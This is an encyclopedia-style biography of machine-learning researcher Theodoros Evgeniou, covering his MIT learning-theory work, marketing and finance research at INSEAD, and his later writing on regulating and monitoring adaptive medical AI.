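# Theodoros Evgeniou: from learning theory at MIT to AI risk and regulation at INSEAD

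## Education at MIT and career at INSEAD

Theodoros (Theos) Evgeniou is a Greek machine-learning researcher who has taught at INSEAD, a business school in Fontainebleau, France, since 2001. Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which computers learn rules from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Evgeniou earned his doctorate in the subject at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2000, under Tomaso Poggio, and his early papers are largely mathematical. Since 2019 he has written mostly about how companies and regulators should handle AI systems, often with Boris Babic, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen.

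Evgeniou's early and late work both deal with the problem of generalisation, which is how well a model trained on some examples performs on new ones. In machine learning, a model is a rule that turns an input into a prediction, and training data are the examples from which the computer sets that rule. As a student, Evgeniou worked with Poggio on detecting pedestrians. The training data for this task might be street photographs that people have labelled, and the model predicts whether anyone is in a new photograph. A program that had only memorised the labelled photographs would score perfectly on them but could not detect pedestrians in new ones.

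A regulator deciding whether to approve a diagnostic program faces a similar problem, because theeventual decision concerns future patients but the evidence comes from past ones. Learning theory usually assumes that new cases come from the same source as the old ones, but a hospital cannot guarantee this, and the program itself may change as it takes in more data. INSEAD's *Decision Sciences* page lists research on how regulators should think about approving AI medical devices or autonomous vehicles, and on how to monitor systems that keep learning through use, among the interests of the department's faculty. Evgeniou has twice chaired that department. The shared problems make his move from theory to regulation easier to understand, though this is an inference from the work and not an explanation he has given.

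### Olympiads and degrees

Most biographies of Evgeniou are based on text he wrote himself, and several repeat it almost word for word. The most complete record with dates is his academic CV, *Theodoros Evgeniou*, from Athens University of Economics & Business, which runs to the summer of 2023. It lists gold medals at the Greek national mathematical olympiads of 1990 and 1991 and a bronze medal at the 1991 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in Sweden.

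The bronze is one of the few items with an independent record. According to the IMO's *Team Score Distribution*, Evgeniou scored 21 points out of 42 and came 133rd out of 312 contestants. He had the second-best score in the Greek team of six, with full marks on the first and fifth problems and none on the fourth and sixth. An older biography, still on Columbia Business School's *Theodoros Evgeniou* page, mentions medals at international olympiads in China, Sweden and Romania, but the CV lists only the Swedish one.

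Evgeniou entered MIT in 1991 and left with four degrees. In 1995 he completed bachelor's degrees in electrical engineering and computer science and in mathematics, with a minor in economics. According to his CV, he ranked first among that year's dual-degree mathematics graduates. He received a Master of Engineering in 1996, with research in artificial intelligence, and then a doctorate in electrical engineering and computer science, with a minor in political science. He was publishing well before he finished his doctorate. *Regularization Networks and Support Vector Machines* (2000), written with Pontil and Poggio, reached its journal in January 1999, and all three authors gave MIT addresses.

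### Between the doctorate and INSEAD

The months between Evgeniou's doctorate and his first INSEAD post are poorly documented. According to the fuller version of his older biography, on Academic Tree's *Theodoros Evgeniou* page, he held positions at companies in Japan and the United States and was involved in a high-tech start-up in Boston before joining INSEAD. The biography gives no company names or dates.

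The start-up may have been Open Ratings, a company that rated buyers and sellers in online marketplaces. In 2000 and 2001 Evgeniou published papers with Giorgos Zacharia, Pattie Maes and others on pricing in online markets where software agents trade and reputation matters. One of the company's patent applications has nearly the same title as those papers. The patent listing *Open Ratings Inc* shows Zacharia as the most frequent inventor and credits Evgeniou on two applications, but does not identify them. According to an announcement from the research firm Forrester, the company was based in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and Maes, of the MIT Media Lab, was a co-founder.

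None of this proves that Open Ratings was the start-up in the biography. It is also unclear whether he worked there after his doctorate, since the company began in May 1999, when he was still a student. According to INSEAD's shorter biography, *Theodoros Evgeniou*, he came to the school after ten years at MIT. Ten full years would run from 1991 to 2001 and leave no gap before INSEAD, but the figure may be nine rounded up.

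### Posts at INSEAD

INSEAD first appointed Evgeniou in technology management rather than decision science, as an assistant professor from 2001. His early teaching cases (written accounts of a company's problem for students to discuss) concern information technology in organisations: the advertising company DoubleClick, the internet company Terra Lycos, and online public services at two English county councils. The case on Kent County Council, written with K. Sengupta, won a European Case Award in 2007. Another, written with K. Pramatari and G. Doukidis, won in 2009 and describes how the Greek supermarket chain Veropoulos Spar ordered stock jointly with its suppliers over the internet.

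His title first included "Decision Sciences" in 2005. The field uses statistics, models and psychology to study how people and organisations make choices under uncertainty. INSEAD organises it around three questions: how a rational person should decide, how people actually decide, and how to help people, especially managers, decide better. The school lists machine learning among the disciplines the field draws on, along with economics, forecasting and cognitive psychology.

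That training is useful to a business school because many management decisions rest on predictions from past data, such as which customers will answer an offer, what a buyer would pay for a feature, or which of several forecasts to trust. Evgeniou has worked on all of these. In a working paper with Duncan Simester, Artem Timoshenko and Spyros Zoumpoulis, he studies the generalisation problem as it arises in choosing customers for promotions. A company trains its model on people who responded in the past, then applies it to a population that has since changed, so the training data no longer represent the customers it wants to reach. The paper proposes using the timing of past responses to correct for one form of this drift.

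Evgeniou became associate professor with tenure in 2007 and full professor in 2013. He chaired the Decision Sciences area (INSEAD calls its departments "areas") from 2007 to 2010 and again from 2017 to 2019. According to his CV, he also chaired the committee that evaluates faculty in 2014–2015 and co-led a group that revised the faculty guidelines from 2018 to 2021. Four MBA classes between 2009 and 2020 nominated him for the prize for best teacher of a core course.

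From June 2012 to 2018 he was academic director of eLab, which Coursalytics' *Theodoros Evgeniou* profile describes as INSEAD's research centre for data analytics in business. In those years he also developed a data analytics course for MBA students and executives, based on cloud computing and open-source tools. Outside INSEAD he has sat on the editorial board of the *Machine Learning* journal and served as an associate editor for two journals of INFORMS, the professional society for operations research.

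Some of this has changed since 2023. INSEAD's faculty page, *Theodoros Evgeniou*, now lists him as Professor of Technology and Business, while older pages still use "Decision Sciences and Technology Management". The same page lists his roles with the OECD, the World Economic Forum and the consulting firm BCG as past positions. The CV already listed Tremau, a content-moderation company he co-founded in 2021. Fortune Greece's profile, *Θεόδωρος Ευγενίου*, adds a second company he co-founded, NoeSysAI, which advises companies on AI strategy.

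Evgeniou has also been a visiting professor at Athens University of Economics and Business since 2023. In August 2025, he and four co-authors, including Pramatari and Doukidis, published a teaching case on PeopleCert, a testing and certification company. INSEAD Publishing's *Theodoros Evgeniou* page describes the company as the first "unicorn" (a start-up worth over a billion dollars) of Greek origin.

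### Finance and hedge-fund strategies

Finance was a large part of Evgeniou's research for about a decade. Much of this work concerns share buybacks, in which a company purchases its own stock. Finance researchers have long observed that these companies' shares tend to do better afterwards than standard pricing models predict, a pattern they call the buyback anomaly. Evgeniou studied how this anomaly relates to volatility with Enric Junqué de Fortuny, Nick Nassuphis and Theo Vermaelen (2018). He also examined whether a company's position in a network of firms is correlated with its managers' skill in timing buybacks, with Vermaelen, Joel Peress and Ling Yue (2021).

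Two other papers apply machine learning more directly. A 2014 book chapter, written with Massimiliano Pontil, a co-author on the MIT papers, applied regularisation to choosing an investment portfolio. Regularisation adds a penalty for complexity when a model is fitted, so that it does not follow noise in its training data. A 2022 paper with Ahmed Guecioueur and Rodolfo Prieto used machine learning to examine which variables help predict the returns of individual firms, and how much these variables differ between firms. Poor generalisation is a serious problem with market data because the data are noisy and anyone who tries enough rules on past prices will find one that would have made money.

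He was also involved in developing hedge-fund strategies with more than $100 million invested, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *Theodoros Evgeniou* page, which places this "in the past". BCG Henderson Institute's *Theodoros Evgeniou* profile calls the strategies systematic, meaning that fixed rules computed from data decide the trades. The biography at Coursalytics gives his recent focus as statistical arbitrage, which is trading on small statistical regularities in prices. That biography probably dates from 2017 or 2018, since it describes him as both eLab's director and area chair, and this date fits the run of finance papers.

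These accounts do not name a fund or report a return. Investors trusted the strategies with the $100 million, but that figure does not measure how the strategies performed. INSEAD's current biographies do not mention the subject.

### The publication record

Evgeniou's work in different fields overlapped in time, and he often kept a co-author from one field when he moved to the next. The table groups the main lines of work on his CV and gives their years of publication.

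| Years | Field | Examples | Frequent co-authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998–2009 | Learning theory and its early applications | *Regularization Networks and Support Vector Machines* (2000); *Learning Multiple Tasks with Kernel Methods* (2005) | Pontil, Poggio, Argyriou |
| 2002–2008 | Information systems in organisations | *Barriers to Information Management* (2005) | Pramatari, Doukidis |
| 2005–2013 | Marketing and the measurement of preferences | *Generalized Robust Conjoint Estimation* (2005) | Toubia, Hauser, Abernethy |
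| 2014–2022 | Finance | *Volatility and the Buyback Anomaly* (2018) | Vermaelen, Nassuphis |
| 2017–2022 | Medical data and epidemics | *Reproducible Evaluation of Classification Methods in Alzheimer's Disease* (2018) | Samper-González, Vayatis |
| 2019 onwards | Explaining, managing and regulating AI | *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine* (2019) | Babic, Gerke, Cohen, Martens |

Evgeniou wrote only a few papers on Alzheimer's disease, but they matter to his later work. In 2017 and 2018 he and his colleagues tried to make research on diagnosing the disease from brain scans reproducible, so that other groups could rerun a published method and compare it fairly with their own. One of the papers, *Yet Another ADNI Machine Learning Paper?*, refers in its title to a data set that many such studies use. His first article on regulating medical algorithms appeared in 2019, so he came to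 that subject with recent experience of how hard it is to check a medical model's reported accuracy.

His output also rose sharply with the change of subject. The journal section of his CV, which includes magazine articles, has 48 entries, not counting a duplicate. Nineteen date from 2019 to 2023, compared with seven from the previous eight years. Eleven of the nineteen are about the regulation, ethics or management of AI, and three more are about methods for explaining what a model has done. Four of the nineteen are articles in *Harvard Business Review*, so the rise partly reflects shorter pieces for a wider audience. He continued to do technical work, including a model for deciding who could safely leave isolation during the Covid-19 epidemic and a study of AI in power systems that rely on wind and solar energy.

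Evgeniou's newest work is about people who use AI. In *How to Use AI Without Eroding Critical Thinking*, Tamisier-Fayard, Evgeniou and Fayard (2026) warn that employees who hand difficult thinking to chatbots may lose the judgement they need to check the answers. The article came out in October 2026, after one by the same authors in *Harvard Business Review* in July. Evgeniou and Anne-Laure Fayard also wrote a teaching case on the computer company Unisys in 2004.

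Citation counts for this work vary widely by database. According to his CV, Evgeniou has more than 13,000 citations on Google Scholar and an h-index of 38, meaning that 38 of his publications have at least 38 citations each. His Scinapse profile shows 3,697 citations to 75 publications and an h-index of 26. Google Scholar searches more widely and counts citations in working papers and theses, which probably explains much of the difference. His citation count has grown quickly, from just over 5,000 in the biography from about 2017 or 2018. The CV gives citation counts or rankings for only a handful of individual papers, all on learning theory.

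## Learning from few examples: the MIT theory and its use in marketing

Evgeniou's papers on learning theory grew out of the question of how a computer can recover a rule from a few noisy measurements of it, which Poggio's group at MIT had worked on since at least 1990. The group treated this as drawing a curve through scattered points. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, so the data alone do not determine the right one. Mathematicians call such a problem ill-posed. A curve that hits every point is usually a poor choice because it also fits the errors in the measurements.

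Evgeniou and Pontil, his co-author in Poggio's group, kept writing together after Evgeniou moved to INSEAD and Pontil to the University of Siena and later University College London.

### One formula for two methods

By the late 1990s the field had two well-developed ways of learning from sparse data. Regularization networks came from the mathematics of approximating functions, and support vector machines came from the statistical theory of Vladimir Vapnik. In their 2000 paper, Evgeniou and colleagues put both into one framework. Each method looks for the rule f that makes this total as small as possible:

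(1/l) Σ V(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) + λ‖f‖²

- l is the number of training examples. Example i has an input xᵢ, such as the pixels of a photograph, and a correct answer yᵢ.
- f(xᵢ) is the rule's prediction for that input.
- V is the loss, meaning the cost of predicting f(xᵢ) when the answer is yᵢ. Σ adds up the losses, so the first term is the average error on the training data.
- ‖f‖² measures how complex the rule is. For most common choices, a curve that wiggles rapidly scores higher than a smooth one.
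- λ is a number, zero or more, that sets how heavily complexity counts against a rule.

The measure of complexity depends on a kernel K, a function that gives the similarity of two inputs. The Gaussian kernel, for example, is 1 for identical inputs, about 0.37 for inputs one unit apart and about 0.02 for inputs two units apart. For any kernel, the best rule has the form f(x) = Σ cᵢK(x, xᵢ), sometimes with a constant added. To predict a new case, the computer compares it with every training example and adds up the similarities, each multiplied by a weight cᵢ. The computer can therefore find the best rule by finding l weights, one for each training example, instead of searching through infinitely many curves.

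The two methods differ only in the loss:

| Method | Loss | Predictions that cost nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Regularization network | The error squared | Only exact ones |
| Support vector machine, predicting a number | The size of the error minus a tolerance ε, or zero if the error is smaller than ε | Any within ε of the answer |
| Support vector machine, predicting one of two classes (y = +1 or −1) | 1 − y·f(x), or zero if that is negative | Those on the correct side by a margin of at least 1 |

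With squared error, each example's weight is proportional to its remaining error, so nearly every example has some influence. A support vector machine gives zero weight to the examples it already predicts well enough. The rest, called support vectors, determine its prediction rule. This suits yes-or-no problems such as detecting pedestrians, where the hard cases lie near the boundary between the classes. Squared error gives more emphasis to the most common cases, which may be far from that boundary.

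### A worked example

Suppose the rule is a straight line through the origin, f(x) = wx, and the training data are two points, (1, 1) and (2, 3). With squared error, and w² as the measure of complexity, the total to minimise is

½[(1 − w)² + (3 − 2w)²] + λw²

Setting the derivative to zero gives w = 7/(5 + 2λ). The slope is 1.4 without a penalty, 1.0 at λ = 1, and 0.28 at λ = 10.

The penalty makes the rule less sensitive to noise. If the second measurement had been 4 instead of 3, the slope would have risen from 1.4 to 1.8 without the penalty, but only from 1.0 to about 1.29 with λ = 1. The penalty also worsens the fit, raising the average squared error on the two points from 0.10 to 0.50, and it pulls every estimate towards zero, whatever the true slope is. With λ = 1, the estimate is exactly right if the true slope is 1 and the second measurement was off, but if the true slope is 1.5,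 the unpenalised estimate is closer.

So the rule's accuracy depends on choosing λ well. Researchers often do this by cross-validation. They hide part of the training data, fit the rule to the rest with several values of λ, and keep the value whose rule best predicts the hidden part.

### Why a simpler rule should predict better

Regularisation was already a classical technique in 2000, but its mathematical justification assumed unlimited data. Evgeniou, Pontil and Poggio used Vapnik's theory to justify it for finite training sets. The theory compares a rule's average error on the training data with its expected error on new cases from the same source. The gap between them depends on how many different patterns the family of candidate rules could fit.

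One measure of this capacity is the VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the largest number of points that the family can divide into two groups in every possible way. For straight lines in a plane it is three. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that, with probability at least 1 − η, the expected error exceeds the training error by no more than

(B − A) √[(h ln(2el/h) − ln(η/4)) / l]

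where h is the VC dimension, e is the base of natural logarithms, and A and B are the lowest and highest possible losses. For straight lines separating two classes, with 95% confidence, the formula allows a gap of up to 45 percentage points in the error rate with 100 examples and 16 points with 1,000. The guarantee holds whatever the source of the data, but it is loose, and Evgeniou and his co-authors warned that bounds based on the VC dimension usually are.

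Vapnik's remedy was to arrange the candidate rules in nested families of growing capacity and choose the family that best balances fit against capacity. Several researchers had argued that this scheme could not justify support vector machines unless the families depended on the data. The 2000 paper extended the scheme to cover both support vector machines and regularization networks, using families fixed in advance. In this account, λ controls capacity, and a smaller training set requires a simpler family.

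The paper is mainly a review. An earlier version, *A unified framework for Regularization Networks and Support Vector Machines* (1999), by Evgeniou, Pontil and Poggio, circulated as an MIT memo. The paper's influence came partly through teaching. The reading list for MIT's 2006 course on learning theory, on MIT OpenCourseWare, assigns the published version for four classes.

Evgeniou's doctoral thesis, *Learning with Kernel Machine Architectures* (2000), starts from the same framework and examines the effect of training many kernel machines and combining their outputs. He used proofs and experiments to study combinations with fixed weights and with weights that adapt to the data. The thesis also covers how to represent the data before learning begins.

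### Algorithmic stability

The question about combined machines led Evgeniou to another way of explaining generalisation. VC bounds depend on every rule a method might have chosen. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, derived error bounds from the behaviour of the learning method itself. A method is stable if a small change in the training data, such as removing one example, changes the learned rule little. (Whether a finished medical program gives similar patients similar results is a different matter.)

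The strictest version, uniform stability, uses the largest change in loss that removing one example can cause, across all possible training sets and new cases. If this number shrinks in proportion to 1/m as the number of examples m grows, the training error becomes a reliable guide to the error on new cases. For regularised methods with suitable losses, the bound on this number is inversely proportional to the penalty λ, so doubling λ halves the bound. This is consistent with the smaller jump in the worked example.

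This theory applied only to methods that always give the same rule for the same data, but many methods involve chance. Neural networks usually start from random weights, and bagging trains a method on many random resamples of the data and averages the results. *Leave One Out Error, Stability, and Generalization of Voting Combinations of Classifiers* (Evgeniou, Pontil and Elisseeff, 2004) analysed combinations of kernel machines, including a variant of bagging. *Stability of Randomized Learning Algorithms* (Elisseeff, Evgeniou and Pontil, 2005) extended the definitions of stability to random methods in general.

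Their analysis of bagging rests on the fact that if a computer draws m examples at random from a set of m, putting each one back after drawing it, any given example has about a 63% chance of appearing. A single odd example therefore affects only about 63% of the rules in the average. For a support vector machine predicting numbers, this lowers the stability bound from 1/λ to roughly 0.632/λ. For the nearest-neighbour method, which copies the answers of the most similar training examples, the bound does not improve, which agrees with experiments by Leo Breiman, the statistician who invented bagging. The 2005 paper also showed that the number of resamples need only grow like the square root of m, whereas the 2004 analysis had required infinitely many.

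Elisseeff and colleagues acknowledged that their results did not prove that bagging improves predictions, since lowering the upper bound on instability does not guarantee a lower error. They also wrote that the bounds were of no practical use for data sets of several hundred or several thousand examples, the size of many at the time.

### Each customer as a learning task

Sparse data is an acute problem in market research, because a company may survey hundreds of people but can ask each of them only a few questions. In conjoint analysis, researchers show people products with different combinations of features and infer from their ratings or choices how much they value each feature. Researchers have too little data to fit a separate model for each person, but fitting a single model to everyone would hide the differences in taste that the company wants to find.

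In 2004 Evgeniou and Pontil proposed a compromise based on regularisation. They treated each person, or each of any set of related problems, as a task t with its own weights, and split those weights into two parts:

wₜ = w₀ + vₜ

All the tasks share w₀, and vₜ is the adjustment for task t. The method adds up the prediction errors on all tasks and puts separate penalties on w₀ and on the adjustments. A heavy penalty on the adjustments pushes everyone towards the same model, while a light one leaves each person's model nearly independent of the others.

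In the worked example, suppose the two points are one customer's answers, and the other customers' answers suggest a slope of 2. Penalizing the distance from 2 instead of from zero raises the slope at λ = 1 from 1.0 to 11/7, or about 1.57. The estimate still uses the customer's own answers but now supplements them with other people's. Ordinary kernel software can solve the full problem with a kernel that treats two answers as more similar when they come from the same person.

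Related tasks may also have something other than an average in common. In *Convex Multi-Task Feature Learning*, Argyriou, Evgeniou and Pontil (2008) assumed that the tasks depend on the same few features, each a combination of the original inputs, and had the computer learn those features. Their penalty takes the square root of the sum of each feature's squared weights across all tasks, adds these roots together and squares the total. If four tasks each put a weight of 1 on the same feature, the penalty is 4, but if each uses a different feature, it is 16, so the method favors shared features. The computer alternates between fitting each task with the features held fixed and updating the features from all the tasks' weights. They proved that this procedure reaches the best solution overall, not just a local one.

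### A test on computer buyers

Evgeniou brought these methods to marketing with several co-authors, including Olivier Toubia, a marketing researcher at Columbia Business School. In *Optimization-Based and Machine-Learning Methods for Conjoint Analysis*, Toubia, Evgeniou and Hauser trace the idea of estimating preferences by optimisation to Linmap, a method that Srinivasan and Shocker published in 1973. Machine learning added a penalty for complexity and a way to set that penalty from the data.

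In 2007 Evgeniou, Pontil and Toubia published *A Convex Optimization Approach to Modeling Consumer Heterogeneity in Conjoint Estimation*, which presents a method that pulls each person's estimated preferences towards the population average. The established method, hierarchical Bayes, also does this. It assumes that individual preferences follow a probability distribution across the population, then samples preferences that are plausible given the survey answers. How strongly it pulls the estimates depends partly on prior settings the analyst supplies. The 2007 method instead minimises a penalised error and sets the strength of the penalty by cross-validation on the survey data.

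Argyriou and colleagues later compared several of these methods on an existing survey in which 180 people rated how likely they were to buy each of 20 personal computers, on a scale from 0 to 10. Thirteen yes-or-no attributes described each computer, including memory, screen size, warranty and price. The methods learned from eight ratings per person and predicted four others. Each person's model had 14 unknown weights, including a constant term, so eight ratings alone could not determine them.

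| Method | Typical error on new ratings (root mean square, in rating points) |
|---|---|
| Separate model for each person | 3.88 |
| Shared selection of the original attributes | 2.01 |
| Shared learned features | 1.93 |
| Hierarchical Bayes | 1.90 |
| Shared learned features with a Gaussian kernel | 1.85 |
| The 2007 method | 1.79 |

Every method that pooled information across people cut the error roughly in half. The choice among them mattered much less. The 2007 method beat hierarchical Bayes by 0.11 points, or about 6%, on one survey. The comparison did not include a single model fitted to all 180 people together, so it does not show how much of the gain came from allowing for individual differences. The most important feature that the computer learned was a trade-off of memory, processor speed and a CD-ROM drive against price, which most of the buyers seem to have shared.

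In the same paper, a test on exam scores from 139 London schools includes a pooled model, which treats all the schools as one. The pooled model explained 22.7% of the variation in scores, separate models for each school explained 23.8%, and models with shared features explained 26.7%. On a third data set, for diagnosing six skin diseases, learning the tasks together brought almost no gain. Argyriou and his co-authors suspected that the six diagnoses had little in common. Multi-task learning helps when the tasks are related, and an analyst may not know beforehand whether they are.

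### Where these methods stand now

Marketing researchers continued to refine the approach. *Modeling Multimodal Continuous Heterogeneity in Conjoint Analysis* (Chen and colleagues, 2016) deals with customers who fall into distinct segments, for whom a single population average is a poor target. *An Affine-Subspace Shrinkage Approach to Choice-Based Conjoint Estimation* presents a method that chooses the target from the data as part of the estimation. *Estimation methods for choice‐based conjoint analysis of consumer preferences* compares optimisation methods with hierarchical Bayes, still the standard benchmark, on eight sets of field data, and describes earlier comparisons of this kind as almost non-existent.

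Kernel methods are no longer central to machine learning as a whole. A standard kernel method compares every training example with every other, which means a trillion comparisons for a million examples. It also relies on a measure of similarity chosen in advance. Deep neural networks learn their own features from very large data sets, and during the 2010s they displaced kernels for images, speech and text. Kernels are still useful for small data sets and for choosing the next trial in expensive experiments. Theorists also use them to study neural networks, since very wide networks can behave like kernel methods during training. However, VC bounds do not explain why large networks often predict well even when they have enough capacity to memorise their training data.

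Multi-task learning is now so common that researchers often do not call it by that name. One large language model can translate, summarise and write code with the same weights, and developers often adapt such a model to a new job by training a small set of additional weights. This closely resembles Evgeniou and Pontil's combination of a shared part and a small adjustment, although the technique developed separately. The shared part is now learned from vast amounts of text instead of a few hundred survey answers.

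## Regulating medical algorithms that change: the work with Babic, Gerke and Cohen

From 2019, Evgeniou studied the problem of generalisation in medical regulation. He worked with Boris Babic, Sara Gerke and I. Glenn Cohen on what regulators should do when an algorithm, or the patients it assesses, may change after approval.

Babic has degrees in law, philosophy and statistics, according to HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*. He was an assistant professor of decision sciences at INSEAD in 2019 and had moved to the University of Toronto by 2021. The University of Hong Kong added his work to its research repository in 2023, which suggests he later moved there. Gerke and Cohen work on health law and bioethics. In 2019, Gerke was a research fellow at Harvard Law School's Petrie-Flom Center, and Cohen was a Harvard law professor and the centre's faculty director, according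 to INSEAD's *Continuous monitoring is necessary to reduce risk in AI*. Cohen is still at Harvard. Gerke moved to Penn State Dickinson Law and then to the University of Illinois College of Law.

Their backgrounds suggest that Evgeniou and Babic contributed expertise in how predictive models fail, and Gerke and Cohen in what a regulator can legally require. But the four share equal credit for the group's two articles in *Science*. They also wrote about company risk for *Harvard Business Review*.

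### The update problem

A locked algorithm gives the same output for the same input and does not change with use, while an adaptive one may change as it is applied to new data. In early 2020 every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised was locked, and a company that changed its algorithm would probably have needed a new review. Companies therefore had good reasons not to update their products, since a review costs money and takes time, and asking for one signals that the current version has a fault.

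In April 2019 the FDA proposed a way round this. A company would describe its intended changes in advance, along with its method for making them, and could then update the product without starting again. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine*, called the underlying choice the update problem: should a regulator authorise only the version it reviewed, or also the later versions? They thought the FDA's proposal missed the main risks, which Babic and colleagues identified as these:

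- **Concept drift** is a change in the relation between the inputs and the outcome. Before 2020 a program might have learned that fever and a dry cough in winter usually meant flu. Once Covid-19 spread, the same symptoms often meant something else.
- **Covariate shift** is a change in the mix of patients. Suppose a program is right about 95% of patients under 60 and 80% of older ones. It will be right 92% of the time in a hospital where four-fifths of the patients are under 60, but only 83% of the time where four-fifths are older.
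- **Instability** means that a tiny change in the input can change the output a great deal. A program might call a mole benign in one photograph and malignant in another taken a second later. (The algorithmic stability in Evgeniou's earlier papers concerned changes to the training data instead.)

Locking an algorithm prevents none of these. The two hospitals in the second example, for instance, use the same program. A plan fixed in advance doesn't either, because it covers the changes a company intends to make, while drift and shift come from outside. Babic and his co-authors therefore advised regulators to focus more on continuous monitoring and less on plans for future changes. They suggested that AI systems might eventually do some of this by monitoring each other.

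Monitoring can be slow to detect errors, because a hospital can count them only after it learns the right answers, which may take years with a missed tumour. A change in the mix of patients shows up sooner, but it does not prove that anyone has been harmed. The Paragon Health Institute, in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025), also warned that badly aimed monitoring rules could delay useful devices and burden companies even where a program's variable output endangers nobody.

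The FDA kept its approach of reviewing planned changes in advance. Congress gave this approach a legal basis in December 2022, and two years later the agency issued final guidance on what it calls predetermined change control plans. In such a plan, the company describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will collect data and retrain, test and release each update, and assesses the risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission, as long as the device keeps its intended use and each update passes the agreed tests. For example, a company could plan to retrain a skin-cancer program on pictures from new cameras, but not to extend it to a different disease.

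This removes much of the reason not to update, but it is also the kind of advance plan that Babic and colleagues wanted regulators to rely on less. The FDA has taken up part of their other advice. Its guidance on change plans covers monitoring after an update, and a January 2025 draft recommended monitoring for AI devices more generally. But guidance does not bind companies, and a company that intends no changes does not need a change plan, even though its locked device can drift as badly as any other.

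### Lessons from drug safety

Drug regulators have long monitored products after approval, a practice known as pharmacovigilance. In 2021 the medical informatics researcher Peter Embi proposed "algorithmovigilance" as the equivalent for algorithms in health care. In *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (2024), Balendran, Benchoufi, Evgeniou and the epidemiologist Philippe Ravaud worked out what this would involve.

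Drug trials seldom have more than 3,000 participants. A trial of that size has about a one-in-four chance of including even one case of a reaction that affects one patient in 10,000, so regulators depend on reports from ordinary use. Balendran and his co-authors wanted patients, nurses, hospitals and developers all to be able to report a suspected AI failure. A report would record the software version, the equipment, how the data were processed and what happened before the suspected failure. Hospitals would need to use the same terms, or two of them could report the same fault without anyone noticing that the reports matched.

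A report shows only that an injury occurred while a program was in use. With a drug, a doctor can stop the treatment to see whether the reaction fades, and sometimes restart it to see whether the reaction returns. The equivalent for software is to recreate the failure and remove one component at a time to find out whether the fault lies in the scanner, the program or the way staff read the result. The paper also proposed a version of the leaflet in a medicine box. It would list known failures by frequency and seriousness, give the program's performance for different groups of patients, and name any groups on which nobody had tested it.

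The authors acknowledged that the comparison with drugs has limits. A program's performance depends much more on its surroundings than a drug's does, and investigating a failure may require access to patients' records. However, software is easier to correct. The paper proposes the scheme but does not test it.

### The system view

Balendran and colleagues complained that existing monitoring consists mostly of statistical tests on a program's output and ignores what people do with that output. Evgeniou had made the same complaint four years earlier with Gerke, Babic and colleagues. In *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software* (2020), they argued that regulators should judge a medical algorithm together with its users, the hospital's workflow and the insurer's payment rules.

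Their main test case came from the FDA's 2019 proposal. A program watches a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and alerts a doctor when the patient is about to become unstable. After the company retrains it, the program catches as many cases as before, with the same rate of false alarms, but can sound the alert 15 minutes before the trouble starts. The new version is plainly a better product, but it may not work better on the ward, because staff who respond to an alert and find a patient who still looks well may come to distrust the alerts and ignore them. Nobody can tell whether this will happen without testing the program on people.

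Computer-aided mammography is a real example. In the early 2000s the US Medicare programme paid extra for software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays. A large study by Constance Lehman and colleagues in 2015 found that radiologists detected 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it. Gerke and her co-authors attributed the poor results to the way physicians interacted with the software. Lehman's study compared readings in ordinary practice and did not randomly assign radiologists to use the software, so it is stronger evidence that the software failed to help than that it did harm.

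Payment rules can have a similar effect. A regulator might approve a program on the understanding that doctors can always overrule it, but few doctors will do so if the insurer pays only for the treatments the program recommends. The authors also concluded, contrary to the usual preference for human control, that a more autonomous program may be easier to regulate because there is less human behaviour to predict.

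Applied fully, the system view would require regulators to approve a program for one hospital at a time, with named users and known staffing, and to review that approval whenever conditions changed. Britain's fertility regulator does something like this for mitochondrial replacement, a technique for preventing certain inherited diseases. It licenses each clinic and then approves each patient. Gerke and colleagues conceded that a full version for medical AI was "out of reach for today's regulators", who lack the expertise, money and political support. The FDA has also traditionally held that it does not regulate the practice of medicine. Gerke and colleagues doubted that a complete change was desirable, since it might discourage innovation.

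They asked for smaller steps instead, such as studies of how doctors and nurses react to a program, compulsory training for users, and clinical trials in the settings where hospitals will use it. The FDA had already required a training programme for IDx-DR, which screens eye photographs for diabetic damage.

Even these steps create a difficulty for the group's earlier argument, because they believe much of the value of medical AI lies in frequent updates. If each update needs new tests on doctors and nurses, companies will make fewer of them. The group recognised this but did not settle how to balance testing against frequent updates.

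### Explanations of opaque models

In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic, Gerke, Evgeniou and Cohen argued against requiring explanations for opaque medical programs. Many lawmakers and researchers had hoped that explanations would help doctors use such programs well. The argument depends on the difference between interpretable and explainable AI. A person can follow an interpretable model directly, because it is something like a short list of rules or a weighted sum. With explainable AI, an opaque model makes the prediction, and a second algorithm, trained on the opaque model's predictions rather than the original patient data, produces a simpler account of it.

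That account may be wrong about how the program reached its result. For example, an explanation might attribute a program's sepsis warning to the patient's age and heart rate. The program may actually have relied on which ward ordered the blood test, if older patients with fast pulses tend to be on that ward. The doctor would then have a plausible medical story and more confidence in the program, but no better idea of how it works. Babic and colleagues called this "ersatz understanding". Better engineering can't remove the problem altogether, because if the simple account matched the opaque model in every case, the hospital could use the simple one instead.

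Evgeniou, Babic, Gerke and Cohen recommended that regulators ask for clinical trials of higher-risk devices instead. Doctors prescribe many drugs without knowing how they work, because they trust the trials and the people who checked them. Most AI devices, however, had reached the US market by a route that requires only substantial equivalence to an existing product, usually without a clinical trial.

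They made an exception for decisions about fairness. They would accept an opaque model for detecting irregular heart rhythms if it was more accurate, but they wanted an interpretable model for deciding which kidney patients get access to a limited number of dialysis machines, even if it was somewhat less accurate.

In 2022, Evgeniou, Sofie Goethals and David Martens of the University of Antwerp measured how much performance is lost by using interpretable models instead of opaque ones. They took 90 public data sets, each a table of cases to sort into two classes, and trained models on three-quarters of every table. The interpretable models were decision trees, rule lists and weighted sums with no more than seven elements. The opaque ones included neural networks, large collections of decision trees, and support vector machines. On the remaining quarter, the best opaque model outperformed the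 best interpretable one in 62 of the 90 data sets. The gap was small for most data sets and very large for a few.

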